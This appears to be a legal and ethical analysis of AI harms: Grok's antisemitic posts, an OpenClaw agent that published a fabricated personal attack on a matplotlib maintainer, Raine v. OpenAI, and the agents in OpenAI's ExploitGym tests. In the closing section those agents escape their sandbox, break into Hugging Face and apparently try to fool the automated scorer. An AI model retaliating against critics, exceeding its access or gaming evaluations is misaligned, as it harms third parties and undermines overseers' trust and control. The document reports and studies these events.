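German authorities can investigate even when a system is hosted abroad, if a German developer was involved or a German citizen used it. The researchers think German law also reaches wholly foreign cases of child sexual abuse material. Steffen Herbold, the computer scientist who led the team, would not say that xAI had committed a crime. He said safeguards had to be effective and up to date, and doubted that restricting Grok's image tools to paying users was enough, given how easily people were getting round its protections.

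## Personality instructions that led to unrequested attacks

Most of the obscene chats and sexualised images in the Chinese cases and on X began with a user's request. In two other cases, people gave a model a combative personality and it attacked someone, but nobody has shown that anyone requested the attack. Grok praised Hitler on X in July 2025, sometimes without prompting. In February 2026, an AI agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code. The instructions in both cases described how the model should speak, and the people who wrote them could have wanted that style without wanting the attacks.

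### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, the @Grok account praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). It also called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", so users had evidently provoked some of the replies. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok made some of the Nazi references without being prompted.

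Journalists pointed to a line in Grok's published prompt. xAI had added several instructions to the prompt at 7:01 pm Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, an article from The Verge. One told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated". Another told it to assume that subjective views in the media were biased.

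xAI blamed different text. In a statement late on 11 July, it said that a software update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had unexpectedly brought back "deprecated" instructions, meaning old ones that engineers had marked for disuse. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company named three lines as the cause. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third began, "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

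Only the first of these lines invites offence. The other two would suit any chatty bot and would probably have done no harm in a reply to a post about football. But if the posts above Grok's reply were hateful, a reply that matched their tone would be hateful too. xAI said the lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" to engage users, and to reinforce any leanings users had already triggered, including hate speech earlier in the same thread.

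The first of these lines was the sentence that Willison had found missing from the published prompts. xAI says it identified the lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system and run it again to see what changes, which is roughly what the defence wanted the Shanghai court to do with the Alien Chat prompt. xAI's statement gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often Grok produced such replies with and without each line. xAI also had a reason to favour this explanation, because it meant the fault lay in old text that had returned by mistake rather than in the line xAI had just added on purpose.

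The timing gives xAI some support. The "politically incorrect" line appeared in the public prompt about 31 hours before the software update, so if that line alone had been enough to cause the trouble, it should have started sooner. This is not conclusive, because xAI updated the public copy by hand and the line may have taken effect at another time. Fortune (2025) dated the change to the Monday. The new line and the old ones could also have caused the trouble in combination.

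The public line did change Grok's answers. The New York Times put political questions to Grok under successive versions of its prompt, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, though Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. Under the "politically incorrect" instruction, its answer was that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. This is much milder than praising Hitler, but it shows that xAI could shift the model's politics with a sentence and presumably meant to.

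xAI and its owner gave different accounts of how much the model itself was at fault. The company said that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as Wccftech quotes it. On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative. Both could be partly right. If the old lines released something that Grok had picked up in training, removing them would stop the posts, but a differently trained model might have stayed civil under the same lines. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, likewise thought that both Grok's training and the material it drew on had probably contributed. An engineer who wrote "keep it engaging" could have foreseen the result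 only if she knew what the model was likely to say when it tried.

xAI clearly wanted an irreverent chatbot. It removed the "politically incorrect" permission from Grok 3 after the antisemitic posts, but Grok 4's prompt contained one, as The Decoder noted. A revised prompt after the apology kept the permission and required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". xAI seems to have dropped it in mid-July, according to BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses*. Keeping the permission after such an episode looks stubborn, though xAI could answer that its tests had blamed other lines. None of this suggests that the company wanted Grok to praise Hitler, and it deleted posts and apologised when that happened.

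The case for carelessness is much stronger. xAI released an update to a bot that posts publicly to a very large audience, apparently without checking how it would respond to a hateful thread. xAI's engineers noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, and the company says the bot ran until about 3 pm Pacific time. If "morning" also meant Pacific time, Grok kept posting for at least three hours after they knew. Looking for the cause was sensible, but they could have switched the bot off first. The company is more to blame for those hours than for the faulty update, because by then it knew about the problem.

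Officials focused on the posts themselves. Poland's digital affairs minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission, and a Turkish court ordered a block on Grok posts that insulted President Erdoğan. Neither step required proof that xAI had intended the insults. In the United States, most hateful speech about a group is lawful, so a claimant would have had to identify a false statement about a particular person before a court considered whether anyone was at fault.

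### Edits that nobody approved

Two months earlier, Grok had begun bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk himself had circulated, in replies to users who hadn't asked about it. According to the NBC News report *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update*, xAI said someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the chatbot. The company said the edit had bypassed its review process and that it would stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on. In February, it had blamed an employee for a different edit, an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

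An edit like these is good evidence of what the person who made it wanted. Telling a model to take a position on a named subject is close to directing it, and leaves much less open than a request to be blunt. It is harder to decide whether the edit also shows the company's intent. The lack of approval does not settle the question, because the *New York Central* test (scope of the job and some benefit to the company) can cover even conduct that the company had forbidden. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld the company's antitrust conviction even though its purchasing agent had disobeyed both company policy and his manager when he threatened a supplier.

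If an employee of the ghostwriting company added "Nothing is off limits" to the prompt against instructions, hoping to win back subscribers, a court could attribute her purpose to the company. It probably could not if she did it to embarrass her manager. xAI did not publicly identify the person behind the May edit or explain the motive, so outsiders cannot tell which case it resembles. An employee who thought the edit would please Musk might well have believed she was serving the company.

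A company can also easily call an edit unauthorised, and may be tempted to when the text is embarrassing. The claim would be more convincing with records of who made the change, which check it avoided and when a manager first saw it. If the manager left the text in place, it would be evidence of the company's own intent from that day, regardless of who wrote it.

Somebody at xAI had presumably written the July instructions for an earlier version of the bot, and they show what that person wanted from Grok then. According to xAI, nobody chose to put them back into use on 7 July. But an engineer who read the full text going to the model before each release would have caught both the unapproved edit and the revived instructions. After two embarrassing edits in one year, xAI had good reason to carry out that check. Even if a company deserves no blame for what a rogue employee writes, it may deserve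 a good deal of blame for letting one person change what its chatbot tells the public without anyone checking.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Coding agents had been sending the project so many poor contributions that the maintainers began to require a human who could show that they understood each change. Shambaugh explained this in his first post about the attack, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

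In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change that replaced one function with a faster one, and reported that this cut the time for an operation by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was for human contributors. He explained in his blog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had written up the task to give beginners an easy way into the project, and that the maintainers later decided the speedup was too fragile to be worth having anyway.

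The agent searched Shambaugh's record, found that the project had accepted a 25% speed improvement from him, and published an attack of about 1,100 words that named him. In it, the agent accused him of hypocrisy, prejudice and insecurity. According to Shambaugh, the agent also looked up personal information about him and presented invented details as facts. It then posted a link to the attack beneath the closed request, where his colleagues would see it.

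*Two Hours of War* (2026), a log that appeared under the agent's name, has a section headed "Counterattack" and lists "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back" among its lessons. The log shows that the research and the publication were steps in one sequence, which makes a stray error unlikely. It doesn't show whether a person suggested the sequence. The next day the agent published an apology in which it wrote "I crossed a line", as quoted in *WTF*, a report by the German technology site heise. By then the attack was spreading. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online supported the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog.

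### What the operator wrote and how closely anyone watched

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work for long periods with its own tools and accounts. OpenClaw gives each agent a personality file called SOUL.md, which serves as a system prompt, except that the agent can edit it, which is unusual.

About a week after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and published the file. Shambaugh reproduced it in full. Some of its lines are close to OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the default that users start from, but others differ sharply:

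| Default file | The agent's file |
|---|---|
| "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| "Have opinions." | "Have strong opinions." |
| No equivalent | "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." |
| "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." | No equivalent |
| A short list of boundaries | "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." |

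The missing caution could be the most important difference, but OpenClaw has changed the default over time, and it isn't certain which wording this operator started with. *SOUL.md* (2026), a user's lightly edited copy from 24 March 2026, includes advice to be careful with "emails, tweets, anything public". If the February default contained similar advice, a person or the agent itself removed it.

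"Everything else is fair game" is permissive in the same way as "Nothing is off limits", but it follows two prohibitions. The first, which is crudely worded, forbids roughly what the agent did. Nothing in the file mentions researching or attacking critics. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's training.

The operator's other instructions probably mattered as much as the file. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent was to find bugs, submit fixes, keep a blog about its work and document its dealings with people on GitHub. When it reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent had also been encouraged to push back against humans,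 and it did not need to ask permission. An operator who had combined these instructions could have expected the agent to criticise a maintainer in public eventually, though a researched attack on the maintainer's character was harder to foresee.

The operator described their supervision of the agent as "five to ten word replies" and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. The operator says that when the agent reported the angry reaction, their entire reply was "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator has not explained why.

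Much of this account rests on the operator's word. The operator switched between models from several companies, and nobody has established which of them wrote the attack. The agent published its own copy of the file, which matches the operator's but lacks the last few lines. In a sentence between two denials, the operator wrote, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The word "not" is probably missing, but as written the sentence is an admission. The best evidence would be the messages between the operator and the agent, along with every saved version of the file. Shambaugh had publicly asked to see the file's history. The operator has since deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). This may have been just a clumsy way to end the experiment, as Shambaugh had also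 asked for the agent to be shut down.

### Fault in US defamation law

Shambaugh called the post defamatory. To win a defamation case in the United States, a claimant generally has to prove that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about him to someone else, and was at fault, meaning at least careless about whether the statement was true. A defendant can be liable without intending harm, and intent to harm does not make an accurate statement defamatory.

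How much fault a defamation claimant must prove depends on his public status. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled that states may not impose liability for defaming a private person unless the defendant was at fault, and most states require negligence. Public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", the standard from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Spite is not required. Under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), recklessness requires that the defendant in fact had serious doubts about the statement's truth. Shambaugh was probably a private person when the post appeared. News coverage made him better known, but in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) the Court held that defendants cannot make someone a public figure through the attack he is suing over.

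Much of the post may not be defamatory. Shambaugh did reject the code because an AI had submitted it, so that part is true. The claims that he felt threatened or was protecting his territory are mostly speculation about his character, which a court would probably treat as opinion. He would need to rely only on the invented details that were serious enough to hurt his reputation.

He would also have to connect the operator to the publication. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person publishes a statement by communicating it intentionally or "by a negligent act". An operator who gives an agent a public blog and tells it not to ask before responding could meet the negligence part of that definition.

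In the closest American ruling, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected radio host Mark Walters's claim against OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The judge found neither negligence nor actual malice, noting OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users. OpenAI's knowledge that ChatGPT sometimes invents things did not mean it knew this statement was false. The matplotlib operator is in a weaker position on negligence because the agent published its post publicly with no warning or check, whereas ChatGPT answered one user, who soon found that the claim was wrong.

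### Accident, carelessness or a disguised attack

Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. His best evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub. It worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. The posts also came too fast for a person to have researched and written them by hand, and their style is unlike the operator's. This evidence makes a human impostor unlikely, but it is much weaker against a directed attack, since the operator could have started one with a single short message and left the agent to do the rest.

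Someone who sees the attack as an accident can point out that the file contained no instruction to attack anyone, that the agent apologised and that it attacked nobody else. OpenClaw had been in wide use for only about two weeks, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier case like his. This would help the operator defend against a negligence claim, because a reasonable person is expected to guard against foreseeable dangers. It is a weaker defence of the decision to let the agent publish text about a stranger that nobody had read. Language models were already notorious for inventing facts, so anyone running one on a public blog had reason to expect false statements about somebody. If the attack was an accident, the operator deserves only mild blame for its contents, but maintainers who had not agreed to be part of a social experiment still had to deal with it.

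Carelessness fits the known facts best. The operator encouraged or tolerated a defiant character, gave it somewhere to publish and stopped reading its output. It is uncertain how much of that character the operator wrote. Shambaugh thinks the misspellings in "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment" point to a human author. "Don't stand down" has no misspellings, and the operator claims not to know when that line or the one about free speech first appeared. The agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have absorbed material there that it later wrote into its file. If the agent wrote "Don't stand down" itself, the line shows that the operator let a program rewrite its own instructions and didn't check the result, but not whether the operator wanted defiance.

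On this reading, Shambaugh would have a reasonable argument for negligence. One line in the file is directly relevant to truthfulness, because "Stop hedging" and "Commit to a take" push a model towards confident claims, although the file also includes an instruction to read the documents and check the context first. Actual malice would be very hard to prove, since an operator who had not read the post could hardly have doubted anything in it. The six days afterwards raise a separate question, which is whether the operator could be liable for leaving the post up. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California court held that a bar owner could be liable for leaving a defamatory message about a woman on the wall of the men's room after learning of it. Courts might not extend that rule to a blog, but the comparison is morally fair, because by then the operator knew that a named person was objecting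 to the post and could have removed it in a minute.

The suspicion of a disguised attack rests on the operator's anonymity, the lost records, the ambiguous sentence and the half-hearted apology. The operator may also have had a financial motive, because someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, though Shambaugh thinks opportunistic outsiders were more likely responsible. However, the operator had little reason to expect that a quarrel over a chart library would become news. To succeed in a US civil court, a claim must be more likely true than not, and this one does not meet that standard by the victim's own estimate.

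If the operator ordered the attack, that would prove intent to hurt Shambaugh, but Shambaugh would still have to show that the operator was at fault for the false statements. An operator who supplied the false details would have known they were false, while one who typed "write something about this guy" and didn't check the result might only have been negligent. Whether the operator ordered the attack matters far more morally than legally. Using an AI model to humiliate a volunteer and then blaming its personality would wrong him both times, even if every sentence in the post were protected opinion.

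Shambaugh says the exact scenario hardly matters, because both possibilities show that personal harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace. He is right about the danger to other people, but what the operator deserves depends greatly on which scenario occurred. The operator's own words do not help much. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator as writing, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize", although Shambaugh had by then published three posts describing the harm.

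## Raine v. OpenAI and changes to a model's written rules

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT about wanting to die. His parents are suing OpenAI and argue that changes to its written rules for ChatGPT reveal its intent. Any version of a rule shows what a company wanted at the time. A revision also shows a choice, because somebody at the company presumably knew the old rule and preferred the new one, though it is harder to work out why.

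### From a rushed launch to deliberate changes

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, and by late autumn he was telling it about his loneliness and anxiety. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, ChatGPT later discussed methods of suicide with him and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content, but the parents say the company never stopped a conversation.

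In their original complaint, filed on 26 August 2025, the parents alleged that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had brought forward the launch of the GPT-4o model to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", as quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2025). They later alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week.

On 22 October the Raines filed an amended complaint accusing OpenAI of deliberately weakening its rules on suicide twice, in May 2024 and February 2025, to keep users engaged. *News Alert* (2025), a press summary of the complaint, describes the new accusation as a move "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

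It is easy to prove that a company intended to change its rules, because companies nearly always edit them on purpose, but that doesn't show an intention to harm users. On the parents' own account, OpenAI was after engagement and market share. If they are right, the company consciously risked people's lives for commercial gain, which is still recklessness. Their seven claims fit that reading, since none is an intentional tort. The claims cover defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death, along with a "survival" claim that passes to the parents from Adam.

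The new theory could increase the damages, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *Time*. California allows punitive damages for malice, which includes despicable conduct with "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety. The evidence must be clear and convincing, and an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over the Pinto's fuel tank on this basis, although an Indiana jury had acquitted Ford of reckless homicide. The Raines therefore don't need to prove that anyone wanted a user to die, but proof that senior staff knowingly removed a safeguard would probably help them more than proof of a hurried launch.

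### What the published rules contained

The parents rely on a set of guidelines from 2022 and two versions of OpenAI's public Model Spec. OpenAI published another version five days after the parents filed their amended complaint.

| Document | The parents' reading | Relevant text |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, July 2022 | ChatGPT must refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" |
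| Model Spec, 8 May 2024 | Staying in the conversation comes first | The model "must not encourage or enable self-harm" and "should not change or quit the conversation" |
| Model Spec, 12 February 2025 | Self-harm is no longer prohibited content, only a reason for extra care | The same ban, under its own heading, and "never change or quit the conversation" |
| Model Spec, 27 October 2025 | Published after the amended complaint | The ban now covers indirect signs of risk, and the "never" line remains |

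The parents are right that OpenAI told the model to stay in these conversations, and the wording became firmer when "should not" changed to "never". Their description of the old rule is less accurate. The 2022 guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse a certain kind of content, but they did not clearly require a refusal whenever someone mentioned suicide. A boy who writes that life feels meaningless, for example, is not obviously asking for that content.

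They also call engagement the "primary directive", which reverses the order in OpenAI's documents. OpenAI's May 2024 draft made the ban on encouraging self-harm a rule that users and app developers could not override, and made the guidance on mental-health conversations a default they could change. In February, OpenAI (2025) gave the ban the highest level of authority and left the guidance at a lower one. *News Alert* is wrong that this version "downgraded" the ban to an instruction to take care. In their amended complaint, the plaintiffs concede that the ban remained and argue instead that OpenAI knew it did not work.

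The February version did change the ban's classification. The May draft listed it under dangerous information, alongside chemical and biological weapons. The new version moved it to a section on risky situations, outside the list of "disallowed content". The parents contrast this with requests for copyrighted material, which ChatGPT refused outright. Their complaint about OpenAI's priorities is fair, but both versions include an example in which the model refuses to describe methods of suicide and offers support.

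The drafters seem to have written the line about quitting to prevent brush-offs like the one in another example. A user writes that he might kill himself, and the approved reply offers sympathy and a crisis line number. One reply marked as a violation is "I don't feel comfortable talking about this, let's instead talk about", followed by a change of subject. A model could obey both instructions by refusing to discuss methods while continuing to talk, so they are not the "unresolvable contradiction" that the parents describe.

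The parents also object that OpenAI told the model to assume users meant well and forbade it to ask about their intentions. But when OpenAI announced the May draft, it listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the defaults. The February version is closer to the parents' description, because in one of its examples, asking a user whether he really plans to build a bomb counts as a mistake. That example concerns crime, though, and the guidance on suicide has no similar example.

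The parents have a better argument about long conversations. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". If OpenAI already knew this when it told the model never to quit a conversation, it was keeping at-risk people in the conditions where the ban was most likely to fail. The parents would not have to show that the two rules contradict each other, but they would need evidence of what OpenAI knew at the time.

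### Public rules, hidden prompts and training

The parents repeatedly write that OpenAI "programmed" ChatGPT with these rules. The Model Spec is written guidance rather than a program or a system prompt. In May 2024 OpenAI intended it for researchers and data labellers, people who write or rate sample replies. A training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback then adjusts the model towards the replies they prefer. The 2022 guidelines seem to have had similar readers, since they address the person doing the task as "you" and say that "the Assistant" should refuse.

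A rule's publication date may therefore differ from the date it began to affect ChatGPT. In the May draft, published five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI wrote, "We have not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although it had based parts of the draft on documents already used in training. The sentence about not quitting could have come from one of those documents, perhaps written long before Google's launch date was a concern, or OpenAI could have added it that week. The February version instructs a model to follow "the specific version of the Model Spec that it was trained on", so the new wording may have affected Adam's conversations late or not at all.

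This uncertainty weakens the parents' most striking figures. According to *News Alert*, Adam had a few dozen chats a day in January 2025, and 1.6% of them contained self-harm language. By April he had 300 a day, and 17% did, so the number of such chats rose from at most about one a day to about 50. The press summary attributes the rise to the February revision, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have produced the same pattern with an unchanged model. OpenAI could check whether other users' conversations about self-harm also grew longer when a newly trained model came out. If they did, the training would be a more likely cause.

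The Model Spec is much stronger as evidence of what OpenAI wanted. In February 2025 the company described it as "fully consistent with our intended model behavior", and it has since called it a "north star". After describing the document this way, OpenAI cannot easily dismiss it as publicity.

But the public rules were only part of what shaped the model. The February version also mentions non-public policies and system messages, which the model must keep secret. The parents would need those texts for the period when Adam was using ChatGPT, along with the labellers' instructions and ratings. If labellers regularly preferred warm replies to refusals, the model could have learned to put agreeableness ahead of the ban, whatever the Model Spec said. The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing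 an update it released two weeks after Adam's death.

Some of the replies in the complaint plainly broke the published rules. The guidance told the model to encourage people to seek support, yet when Adam wrote that he wanted someone to notice and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to let his family find out. The parents say that such replies followed a three-step formula of acknowledging emotion, reassuring the user and continuing to engage. The formula describes the tone well, but it treats encouragement to seek help as reassurance and omits the crisis resources that the guidance also mentions. The model may have learned the guidance's tone better than its instructions. That would be evidence of a badly made product, but it would not show that OpenAI wanted those replies.

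### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI said that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. It also said he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025). According to the news report *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, OpenAI also said he was taking medication that could make suicidal thoughts worse.

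OpenAI also blames Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of ChatGPT, as quoted by TechSpot. Its terms barred under-18s and conversations about self-harm, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, and warned people that they used the product at their own risk. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". He also accused OpenAI of ignoring the family's most damaging evidence.

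News reports do not describe how OpenAI interprets the rule changes, but the published texts support a good argument for the company. OpenAI could say that it never lifted the ban on encouraging self-harm, that it replaced a curt refusal with advice to listen and refer people to help, and that the worst replies violated its instructions. This argument would be strong against a claim that OpenAI intended those replies, but much weaker against a claim that the product was unsafe, because it amounts to admitting that ChatGPT did not do what the company wanted.

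OpenAI's other defences vary in strength. A hundred referrals suggest that one safeguard often worked, but they do not excuse other replies that helped him plan. His earlier illness is relevant to causation but does not settle it, because the test under California law is whether a defect was a substantial factor in the death, and a death can have several such factors. The terms of use may help OpenAI legally, but they count for little morally, because nobody should expect a contract to restrain a suicidal teenager. The court has the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot tell whether the parents' excerpts are representative.

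The parents' theory also raises the question of whether the rule changes affected ChatGPT's replies, which OpenAI's reported answer barely addresses. Even if the replies contributed to Adam's death, they might have been much the same under the 2022 guidelines. The experiment the defence wanted in the Alien Chat case needed only two prompts and one model. To test the effect of the rule changes here, an expert would have to train comparable models on the old and new guidance, then test both in conversations lasting weeks. Using older versions of ChatGPT, if OpenAI has kept them, would cost less, but it would be harder to isolate the effect of the guidance because many other things changed between versions.

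On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge placed the Raines' case in a group of 13 lawsuits, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). On 4 August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No ruling on OpenAI's intent or on punitive damages had been reported as of that month. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general announced their own suits against the company, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

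### Why a company might loosen such a rule

The parents think OpenAI changed the rules to keep people talking. A chatbot company benefits when users come back, but under *Grokster* that kind of incentive does not prove intent on its own. OpenAI's public explanation gives the parents little help. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced the February revision, emphasised customisation and intellectual freedom, with guardrails against "real harm". The parents quote the revision's aim of maximising users' autonomy but leave out its condition, "To the extent it is safe and feasible".

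The parents also cite an October 2025 post in which Altman wrote that mental-health restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many users. The post shows that he weighed enjoyment against caution, but he wrote it 17 months after the first change. Internal records from early 2024 would be far better evidence. An experiment measuring how many users left after a refusal would support their theory, especially if product managers had used the result to overrule safety staff.

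OpenAI might instead have concluded that abrupt refusals hurt people. Someone who admits to suicidal thoughts for the first time and receives "I can't answer that" may feel rejected and tell nobody else. The examples in the Model Spec fit this explanation well. Advice from clinicians, complaints from users ChatGPT had turned away, or a study of what people did after different replies would support it, if OpenAI had this evidence before it changed the rule. But clinicians do not necessarily favour open-ended conversation. In September 2025, a group of them recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by immediately saying that it was not human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line.

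The October 2025 revision offers some further support for this explanation. OpenAI (2025) extended the ban to cases where a user only hints at suicide, but kept the instruction never to change or quit the conversation, which the parents had just attacked in court. Removing that instruction would have been easy, so keeping it suggests that the company believed in it. Its lawyers may also have worried that removing it would look like an admission of fault.

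A third possibility is that OpenAI knew the change was dangerous and went ahead. The parents point out that the February text mentions the risk of a model "providing self-harm instructions". But OpenAI listed that risk while explaining why some requests require refusal or extra caution, so the passage shows that the company was generally aware of the risk and tried to address it, much as a ban in a company's terms of use would.

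Test results could show more specific knowledge. The parents cite an August 2025 OpenAI report suggesting that GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. If OpenAI had the lower figure before April 2025, its staff knew that the ban often failed in the kind of conversation Adam was having. If they first ran the longer test that summer, the figure shows only that the earlier testing was poor, which points to negligence. OpenAI later tested a newer model on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations and found that it followed the company's standards in 92% of them, compared with 27% for its predecessor. So the company can measure how far its models' behaviour departs from its rules, and the dates and results of its earlier tests should be among the first things the parents ask for.

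These explanations can all be true. The person who drafted the sentence may have wanted to be kind, a manager may have liked its effect on usage, and a tester may have warned both of them about long conversations. The sentence's editing history could show whose motive prevailed. Suppose somebody suggested adding "but end the conversation if the user keeps asking about methods". A note rejecting the addition because it would shorten sessions would be very damaging to OpenAI, while one citing clinicians' concern that it would isolate people would support the company.

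The reason also affects how much blame OpenAI deserves. If it sincerely wanted to help people in distress but never tested the model in conversations lasting weeks, it was careless with people who were depending on it. Trading their safety for more usage would be far worse, even if nobody at the company expected any particular user to die.

### How a product-defect claim avoids the question

The Raines can win without proving any of these motives. Megan Garcia had already taken this approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, her suit against the company behind the companion app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*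 (2025). The surviving claims included defective design and failure to warn. According to Mondaq, whether a chatbot counts as a "product" remained open, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits. The ruling is useful to later claimants, but it did not establish that the app was defective.

In a strict liability claim for defective design, the jury judges the product, not its maker's state of mind. Under *Barker v. Lull* (1978), a design is defective in California if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The changes to OpenAI's rules would still matter. If ChatGPT did refuse these conversations from 2022 to 2024, the parents can argue that a safer design was possible because OpenAI had already used one. OpenAI could answer that refusals were not safer, and the jury would then compare how each approach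 affects people in distress, without having to decide why OpenAI switched.

The October 2025 revision may also be easier to use in this kind of claim. California has a rule like the federal one on later safety improvements, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule does not apply to strict liability claims. The parents could so present the wider ban as evidence that, before Adam died, OpenAI could have told its model to respond to indirect signs of suicide.

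## OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke into other organisations' systems

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The instructions in these tests asked for hacking, unlike those given to Grok and ChatGPT, but the companies meant the agents to attack practice targets. Nobody has shown that an employee chose any of the real victims, which makes prosecution difficult because the main US hacking statute punishes intentional access. Claimants have therefore concentrated on what OpenAI knew and how carefully it ran its tests.

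### What OpenAI told its agents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first disclosure that the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sold to customers, and others on a more persistent research model it never intended to release.

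To measure the most the two models could do, OpenAI ran them with "reduced cyber refusals" and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. In a technical report in August, OpenAI said that it tests research models under "lightweight, generic system prompts". By contrast, the prompts in its coding product, Codex, encourage a model to stay within bounds. OpenAI's accounts do not quote the test prompts, so outsiders cannot tell whether they contained any rule about leaving the sandbox.

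Agents got out anyway and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined records at OpenAI's offices and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents were cheating whether they were looking for the answers to their tasks, as OpenAI says, or mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, as the researchers think.

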